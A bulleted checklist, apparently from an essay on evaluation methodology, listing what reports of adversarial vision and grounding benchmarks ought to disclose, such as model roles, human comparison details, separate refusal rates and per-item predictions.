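- Every model that wrote, filtered or attacked the items, and its scores listed separately from those of other models. Phang and colleagues advise against measuring the difficulty of a test with its own adversary. The ball game's paper names two different models as the filter that removed defective images.
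- Who the human participants were, how many items they saw and what they had to do. The Ref-Adv project page does not explain its two labels for human experts. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, stress that accurate claims about algorithms depend on rigorous human comparisons.
- Success with a target and refusals without one, as two separate rates. A single total, like GroundingME's, can reward a program that always refuses.
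- The result of a fresh human check of items that every model fails. Without one, nobody can tell how many of the items that defeat the whole Qwen3.6 trio have a wrong label.
- How hard the adversary searched, including the number of scenes, the number of training runs and a test in new surroundings. The ball game's policy came from one training run and never faced new rooms.
- The predictions for each item, with its photograph and true answer. Dong and colleagues published these for the Qwen models, which lets others look for causes that the paper did not test.
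- How often such scenes occur in the intended use, or that nobody has measured it. Without this figure, a reader cannot convert the drop into a failure rate.
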